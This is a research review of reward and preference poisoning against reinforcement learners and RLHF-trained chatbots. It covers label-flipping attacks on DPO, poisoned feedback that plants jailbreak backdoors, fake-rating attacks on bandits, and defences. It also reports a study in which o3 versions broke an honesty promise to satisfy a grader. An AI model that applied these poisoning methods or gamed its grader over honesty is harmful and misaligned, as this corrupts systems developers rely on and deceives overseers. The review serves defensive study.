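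Yang, Xu and Lai misstate the bound on RLHF attacks in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026). They write that Nika and colleagues showed that an attacker "needs to append numerous poisoned preference pairs", in numbers that grow linearly with the original data set. The theorems don't show this, because the RLHF bounds that grow with the clean data are upper bounds, and the lower bound for DPO shrinks as the clean data grow. Yang, Xu and Lai are more careful in an appendix, where they write only that a large poisoned set "may be needed".

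Yang and colleagues study a different attack on DPO, in which the attacker can only flip the labels on existing comparisons. Their main observation is that a flip has the same effect at every stage of training. If the policy gives probability $p$ to the recorded preference, the comparison pulls the parameters towards the preferred answer with a strength proportional to $1-p$. After the flip, it pulls them towards the other answer with a strength proportional to $p$. Because the two pulls are in opposite directions, their strengths add, and the total change is $\beta$ times the difference between the two answers' features, whatever $p$ is.

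A lower bound follows quickly. Each answer's list of features has length at most 1, so two lists differ by at most 2, and one flip changes the total pull by at most $2\beta$. Let $g^\dagger$ be the combined pull of the clean data and the penalty when the parameters are at their target values. Training will stop at the target only if the flips cancel this pull, so the number of flips must be at least

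$$\frac{\|g^\dagger\|}{2\beta}$$

If the pull has length 20 and $\beta$ is 0.1, for example, the attacker must flip at least 100 labels. Flipping that many doesn't guarantee success, because the attacker can only change labels on existing comparisons, and for some targets no set of flips works. Yang and colleagues assume that a successful set exists.

Similar reasoning applies to added comparisons in DPO, because the pull of each one is also at most $2\beta$. If the clean data consistently conflict with the target policy, doubling them roughly doubles their pull against it, so the attacker needs about twice as many false comparisons. The statement in the introduction is therefore probably right for many data sets, but the support for it comes from Yang and colleagues' own argument.

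They also tested their methods on real data from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. In one test, flipping seven of the 50 labels moved the trained policy well away from the one trained on clean data. But they had chosen the seven flips first and defined the target policy as the one those flips would produce. The test therefore shows that their methods can find a known set of flips, but not how many flips would be needed to reach a target chosen for some other reason.

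Yang and colleagues take the definition of the policies they study and two technical results from Nika and colleagues. The first result is that DPO training has a single best solution in this setting, and the second is that policies with similar parameters behave similarly. Neither is the step that Nika and colleagues took from Liu and Zhu, or the one they took from Rakhsha and colleagues. Yang and colleagues do cite eight papers that Zhu co-wrote, all in an appendix that surveys earlier attacks on bandits and reinforcement learning. Their mathematics therefore draws on the work of Zhu's group indirectly at most.

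### Citation as background

An early experiment on poisoned preferences came from Zhu's university. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) flipped labels in a public set of comparisons that developers can use to make chatbots less harmful. They aimed to make the trained chatbot give longer answers, which cost more when a provider charges by length, without making it noticeably less safe.

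They flipped 5 per cent of the labels and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the result. It gave a longer answer than a cleanly trained model to 73.10 per cent of the test prompts, compared with 57.09 per cent when they picked the labels at random from those whose reversal would favour a longer answer. The average answer grew from 63 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 86, or to 74 with random flips. The share of harmful answers rose from 7.4 per cent to 9.9 per cent, or to 13.7 per cent with random flips. Choosing the labels deliberately therefore made the attack both stronger and better hidden. The attack failed when they flipped only 1 per cent of the labels.

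These results are for small models from 2023. Wang and colleagues list the models' size as a limitation, along with their assumption that the attacker can see the whole data set.

Wang and colleagues cite three papers from Zhu's group, on contextual bandits, stored data sets and adaptive attacks, in a single sentence of background. They write there that researchers have studied reward poisoning in reinforcement learning generally but have done little to explore its effect on human preference data. The rest of the paper doesn't depend on the three papers, and the experiment could have gone ahead in the same form without them. Wang and colleagues chose the labels by rules of thumb and aimed to encourage a tendency, whereas the group's theorems are about attacks that impose an exact policy. They also don't calculate the smallest attack that would work.

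### No citation

The same month, Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich released *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), which studies a related attack but cites nothing by Zhu's group. They trace poisoning to the 2012 paper by Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, and they trace backdoor attacks, in which a hidden trigger sets off the unwanted behaviour, to a 2017 paper by Xinyun Chen and colleagues. They found that corrupting the reward model required poisoning about 0.5 per cent of the data, while carrying the effect through to the final chatbot required poisoning about 5 per cent.

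Nothing in Nika and colleagues' theory corresponds to that tenfold difference, because their learner always finds the best policy for its reward model. An attacker who changes the reward model enough therefore changes the policy too. In the experiments, however, a chatbot could still behave safely after being trained on a thoroughly corrupted reward model.

Nika and colleagues cite both of these 2023 studies as experimental evidence that RLHF is vulnerable. The group's mathematical work on this subject came after other researchers had shown in experiments that the attack could work.

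### Research on learners that game their own rewards

Safety researchers have also written a lot about learners that interfere with their own rewards. The standard treatment is *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021), a revised version of a 2019 paper. One of its hypothetical examples is an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer. The agent works out how to write its own update and replaces its reward function with one that always gives the maximum reward.

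The paper's survey of related work covers agents that accept being switched off, agents that deceive their own sensors, and Everitt's earlier work on corrupted rewards. It doesn't mention any reward-poisoning attacks, including those by Zhu's group.

An agent changing its own reward function and an outsider changing it are problems that call for different analysis. Everitt and colleagues draw diagrams of cause and effect and look for chains that run from the agent's action, through the reward function, to the reward the agent is trying to increase. Without such a chain, the agent has nothing to gain by changing the reward function. One of their remedies is to have the agent judge its future plans by its current reward function. The agent then has no incentive to rewrite the function, because doing so earns no reward under the current one. This remedy would not protect against an outsider,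 because if someone else had already altered the reward function, the agent would pursue the altered version.

Reward poisoning most closely resembles what Everitt and colleagues call feedback tampering, where the agent influences the human feedback that trains its reward function. Such an agent is in much the same position as a poisoner, so Zhang and colleagues' limit on how far an attack can shift a learner's values would apply to it wherever their other assumptions held. Everitt and colleagues, however, study whether the agent has any reason to interfere.

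Recent work on reward-seeking moves further from poisoning, because nobody has to change a reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is whatever process scores its output. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run without safety training, then trained copies of each version on invented documents about the grader's preferences. In one test, the model had promised to be honest and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87 per cent of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 per cent when they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent.

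In a poisoning attack, the learner responds as it should to false rewards, whereas a reward-seeking model may have trained only on correct ones. Højmark and colleagues explain that whenever the grader rewards the behaviour developers want, a model that follows the grader acts the same way, and earns the same reward, as one that follows the developers' intentions. Developers therefore couldn't tell from the training record which kind of model they had produced, even if they found and removed every false comparison. When Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking and explain why it matters, they draw on research about models that game their training or learn goals of their own, and cite nothing by Zhu's group.

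## Whether the assumed attacker is too strong

People have objected that these attackers are unrealistic since the research began. When Jun and colleagues submitted their bandit attack to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2018, one reviewer asked why the attacker could change rewards arbitrarily and what such an attacker would correspond to in a real setting. The reviewer also asked whether a learner could escape by switching to another algorithm. Liu and Shroff largely answered that question a year later with a more general attack. The three reviewers nonetheless liked the paper, and one thought it might prove "seminal". They all wanted to know how a learner could defend itself.

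A year later, a reviewer of Ma and colleagues' paper on stored data sets found it "pretty obvious" that someone with full control over the rewards can change the policy in any way. The reviewer is right that an attack obviously exists, since the proof takes only a few lines. But most of the paper is about finding the attack that changes the rewards least and bounding the size of that change, which isn't obvious.

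The reviewer also criticised how the paper measured the size of the attack. Ma and colleagues had divided the size of the changes by the size of the altered rewards, which gave figures as low as 12 per cent. If a log has two rewards, 1 and 0, and the attacker swaps them, this ratio is 141 per cent. Adding 100 to both rewards beforehand does not change which policy is best, but it reduces the ratio for the same swap to 1 per cent. The reviewer proposed dividing by how much the original rewards vary around their average, which gives 200 per cent in both cases. On that scale, the vehicle attack would look larger if the original rewards hardly varied.

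Another reviewer called the experiments "underwhelming" because the test problems were very small, and asked whether the method could handle larger ones. The reviewers also praised the paper's originality, organisation and released code. After the authors replied, the scores rose, and the reviewer who had found the result obvious admitted slightly underestimating the topic's importance.

Later critics developed these complaints into three objections: the assumed attacker knows too much, it can alter every reward, and the theorems make every environment look vulnerable.

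### How much the attacker must know

Sun, Huo and Huang (2020) object in *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* that the attackers in earlier work know both the learner's model and the environment's parameters. They think this is possible when the environment is small enough to write out as a table, but hard when it is large.

Zhu's group answered with an attack called U2, described in *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). The attacker starts without knowing the rewards, the transition probabilities or the learning algorithm. The attack needs a succession of learners in the same environment, such as virtual assistants that each learn separately. For the first few learners, the attacker replaces every reward with 0 or 1, chosen by a coin flip. A learner that reliably finds good policies must then keep trying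 every action, because a few tries wouldn't show whether an action was slightly better or slightly worse than the rest. Meanwhile, the attacker records the true rewards and transitions. Once its estimates are precise enough, it attacks the remaining learners by lowering the rewards of non-target actions enough to make the target policy best in every environment that fits its data.

With $L$ learners that each take $T$ steps, the average cost per step is at most

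$$\frac{k_0}{L}\,C+\big(\|\Delta^*\|_\infty+\lambda+m\big)\,\frac{\text{number of mistakes}}{T}$$

Here $k_0$ is the number of learners used for exploration and $C$ is the cost per step of exploring. $\Delta^*$ is the set of changes a fully informed attacker would make, and $\lambda$ is a penalty for each step where a learner departs from the target policy. The extra amount $m$ is due to the attacker's ignorance, and exploring for longer can reduce it. Because $k_0$ grows only with the logarithm of $L$, the first term shrinks as more learners arrive. The second term shrinks as each learner trains for longer.

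Rakhsha and colleagues conclude that the attack can perform "not much worse" than a fully informed one. That is true in the long run, but the exploration phase can be extremely long. One example has four states, two actions, rewards that span a range of 1, noise of about the same size, a discount factor of 0.9, 1,000 learners and a 5 per cent failure parameter. If $m$ is 1, meaning that the attacker accepts changing rewards by as much as their whole range more than necessary, the stopping rule requires about 16 million observations of every action in every state. During that time the learners train on pure noise, which their operators would probably notice. An attacker who had already watched many unpoisoned learners could skip this phase.

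U2 also needs the lists of states and actions, the discount factor and the noise level, and it assumes that every policy visits every state. It can still change every reward by any amount, so it addresses the objection that the attacker knows too much, but not the objection that the attacker has too much access.

Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022), in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, address both. They attack learners that use neural networks, in environments too large for a table. Their attacker needs to know only the number and range of the quantities that describe states and actions. They limit how many steps it may corrupt and how much it may change the rewards, both at each step and over an episode. But its goal is easier, because it only has to make the learner perform badly, not follow a chosen policy. One of their attacks picks a policy at random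 and penalizes every action that departs from it. Another penalizes the actions that a good policy would take, and works best when the attacker has first trained its own learner in the environment for as many steps as the victim.

In Mountain Car, where a car must rock its way up a hill, an attacker trained this way left one learner with the lowest possible score by corrupting 4 per cent of the steps. In Acrobot, where the learner swings up a jointed arm, corrupting 2 per cent was enough. Each version that used no knowledge of the environment failed for one or two pairs of learner and environment.

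These figures count corrupted steps, and the changes at those steps were large. Each step in Mountain Car normally gives a reward of -1, and the attacker could change it by 2.5. Xu and colleagues meant to limit the total change in an episode to the difference between the best and worst possible scores. But the limits they list for Mountain Car and Acrobot are 200 and 500, while the differences are 100 and 400. The two most striking results therefore come from the two tasks with the loosest limits. In *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Singh (2023) later attacked unknown learners in unknown environments to push them toward a specific target policy, again with limits on the attack.

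### How many rewards the attacker must reach

In *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) argue that the bandit attacks of Jun and colleagues and their successors assume too strong an attacker. An attacker can't overwrite the ratings that thousands of real customers give to restaurants, but can open fake accounts. They add that the older model also makes the attacker too weak in one respect, because a fake customer can rate any restaurant, including those the site isn't currently recommending.

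Their attacker can't touch genuine feedback. It can only add records, each with a reward in the valid range. If an arm has $N$ genuine records with average $\hat\mu$, and the attacker wants to pull that average down to $\ell$ with records at the minimum reward $r_{\min}$, it needs

$$n\ge N\,\frac{\hat\mu-\ell}{\ell-r_{\min}}$$

Suppose a restaurant has 100 ratings that average 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Bringing the average down to 0.4 takes 100 fake zeros, and bringing it down to 0.1 takes 700. The attacker has to push each rival's average below the target's, so promoting an unpopular target takes many fake ratings. If the target's average is 0, the attacker must also add good ratings for the target, as in the attacks that *Beyond Reward Suppression* analyses.

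Against UCB, the attacker can add all its fake records for a rival arm in one batch. The records also shrink the arm's exploration bonus, and UCB neglects an arm with many records and a low average for a time that grows exponentially with the number of records. The attacker waits until the learner has picked a rival on the order of $\log T$ times before adding the fake records, and the learner then doesn't return to that arm within $T$ rounds. The total number of fake records grows only as $\log T$. A second version of the attack spreads the records over small batches, with pauses between them, to look less suspicious.

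Zeng and colleagues tested both versions on ten films from MovieLens, a public set of film ratings, with the least popular film as the target. After a million rounds the learner was choosing the target 99.68 per cent of the time. When the same number of fake ratings were added at random moments, the figure was 0.02 per cent, so the attack depends almost entirely on timing.

Their main theorem doesn't cover this experiment because it requires the target's average to exceed the minimum reward by a safety margin. With their settings, that margin is more than 5, while the ratings lie between 0 and 1. They point out that a looser condition is enough if it holds when the attacker adds the records, as it did in the experiment.

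To get the timing right, the attacker must see how often the learner has picked each arm and what average it has recorded. The learner must also accept every record without filtering. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that customers may also rate things the site didn't recommend. If these honest ratings arrive at a steady rate, they dilute the fake ones, and the attacker may have to keep adding records for as long as the learner runs.

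### Environments that resist attack

Ma and colleagues' attack can impose any policy because their learner keeps its estimates in a table, so the attacker can lower the reward of one action in one state without changing anything else. Many learners instead estimate rewards from features that several actions share, so changing one estimate changes others.

Suppose a streaming service predicts a film's rating from how much comedy and how much romance it contains, and an attacker wants it to recommend a film that is half of each. That film's predicted rating is always midway between the predictions for a pure comedy and a pure romance, so it can't be higher than both. If the attacker lowers the ratings of comedies, the service attributes the mixed film's rating to its romance and recommends a pure romance instead.

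Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, turn this into a general test. Xuezhou Zhang, the first author of the 2020 paper on adaptive attacks, is one of the authors. They study linear MDPs, in which rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of known features. The attacker looks for poisoned reward weights $\theta^\dagger$ that give the target policy $\pi^\dagger$ the largest possible lead:

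$$\begin{aligned}
\varepsilon^*=\max_{\varepsilon,\,\theta^\dagger}\;&\varepsilon\\
\text{subject to}\;\;&Q_{\theta^\dagger}(s,\pi^\dagger(s))\ge Q_{\theta^\dagger}(s,a)+\varepsilon\quad\text{for all } a\ne\pi^\dagger(s)\\
&\text{the reward of } \pi^\dagger(s) \text{ stays at its true value}\\
&\|\theta^\dagger\|\le\sqrt d
\end{aligned}$$

The conditions apply in every state that the target policy visits, and $d$ is the number of features. The problem is convex, so standard software can solve it. If $\varepsilon^*$ is positive, the attacker can make the target policy best by changing only the rewards of other actions, so the total change to the rewards grows more slowly than training time, as in earlier attacks of this kind. If $\varepsilon^*$ is zero or negative, the total change must grow in proportion to training time, even against a standard learner with no defences. In the streaming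 example, the attacker can achieve at most a tie, so $\varepsilon^*$ is zero and the service is safe from attacks whose total change grows more slowly than training time.

The test also recovers a threshold from Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper. Give every action in every state its own feature, which turns the linear MDP back into a table, and limit each change to a reward to $\Delta$. The lead is then

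$$\varepsilon^*=\frac{2}{1+\gamma}\big(\Delta-\Delta_{\text{feasible}}\big)$$

which is positive exactly when the cap exceeds the level above which the 2020 paper guaranteed an attack. In the 2020 simulations, attacks also succeeded below that level. This need not be a contradiction, because the 2020 paper counted the steps before the learner adopted the target policy and put no limit on the total change to the rewards.

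An attacker who doesn't know the environment can estimate what it needs while attacking. Under a long list of conditions, the total amount of tampering is then of order $T^{3/4}$ over $T$ episodes, so a hundred times as many episodes require about 32 times as much tampering. If the attacker finds no positive lead with this version of the attack, a different construction might still succeed.

For their experiments, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues used three standard control tasks, with targets such as making a simulated robot run backwards. These tasks aren't linear MDPs, so they trained a neural network to find features that make each task approximately linear, and applied the test to the result. They collected 100 cases of each verdict for each task:

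| Task | Attack reached its goal where the test predicted success | Attack missed its goal where the test predicted failure |
|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 91% |
| Mountain Car | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 97% | 93% |

The test is less reliable when it classes an environment as robust, which is the result that matters to a defender. In Mountain Car, the attack succeeded in about one in eight of the cases classed as robust. The result also depends on the features the network learns, so the same task can be classed as vulnerable in one training run and robust in the next. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues warn that there may be no guarantee for the original environment. Each result also applies to only one target policy, so an environment that resists one target may be vulnerable to another.

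### Why assume the worst

An attack theorem that assumes a strong attacker is less alarming, because perhaps nobody could carry out the attack in practice, but the same assumption makes a defence theorem more useful. If a theorem limits how much a learner can lose whatever an attacker does to 1 per cent of its data, the same limit holds against an attacker who knows less or changes less, because the proof already covers anything that attacker could do.

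*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), which Zhu co-wrote, proves a guarantee of this kind. The attacker inspects a stored log and replaces a fraction $\epsilon$ of the records with anything. When the log covers all the features well and data is unlimited, the loss of the paper's learner is at most of order $H^3d\epsilon$, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode and $d$ is the number of features. The paper also proves that no learner can guarantee a loss below order $Hd\epsilon$.

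The second result doesn't depend on a powerful attacker. Suppose a log has the same number of records for each of 100 combinations of state and action. An attacker who controls 1 per cent of the records can alter every record of one combination, which leaves the learner with no reliable evidence about it. Collecting more data doesn't help if the attacker's share stays the same. The attacker only has to change rewards and know how often each combination tends to appear.

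Guarding against an attack can make a learner do worse when there is no attack. Suppose 5 per cent of the records in a news site's log are for article A, which every visitor who saw it clicked, and the rest are for article B, which half the visitors clicked. If the log is honest, A is better. But an attacker who controls 5 per cent of the log could have replaced every record of A, whose true click rate could be zero. A site that trusts the log shows A, and loses half a click per visitor if there was an attack. Guarding against the attack means showing B, which loses as much if the log is honest. Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove that when the log covers some actions poorly, no learner can do well both with and without an attack unless it is told which case applies. A site that is still running could find out whether A is better by showing it to more visitors and counting the clicks.

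Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, try to limit the damage by assuming more about the attacker. They assume it knows the environment and makes the smallest change to the rewards that lets the target policy outscore every alternative by a margin $\epsilon_\dagger$. The alternatives whose scores it had to lower end up exactly $\epsilon_\dagger$ behind the target, and their true rewards may have been much higher. The defender works out which original rewards could have led to the poisoned ones, then picks the policy with the highest worst-case score across them. In a four-state example, this raised the true score from -0.42 under the target policy to 0.03, compared with 0.34 for the best policy.

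The defender has to guess an upper limit on the margin. If the guess is too low, the defence returns the attacker's policy. If the guess is high and nobody has attacked, the defender may abandon the best policy. An attacker who knows about the defence can also choose a larger margin, but this requires larger changes to the rewards.

The usual argument for worst-case analysis fails here because the defence relies on the attacker being precise. A less informed attacker such as U2 lowers rewards by more than necessary to cover its uncertainty, so it doesn't leave exact ties, and the guarantee no longer applies. Similarly, when Banihashem and colleagues added random noise to the poisoned rewards, the defence could no longer identify all the ties and performed worse, though still better than no defence. A defence carries over to weaker attackers only if its proof covers everything an attacker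 could do within some limit, as the proof for corrupted logs does.

A more recent defence offers no guarantees. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2026) trains a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, to choose actions from a record of past actions and rewards. The transformer is trained alongside a population of attackers that corrupt a fraction of those rewards and are penalised for exceeding a budget. In bandit problems, the resulting learner did significantly better under attack than standard algorithms designed to withstand corruption. But training it requires clean environments and a trustworthy source that supplies the best action.
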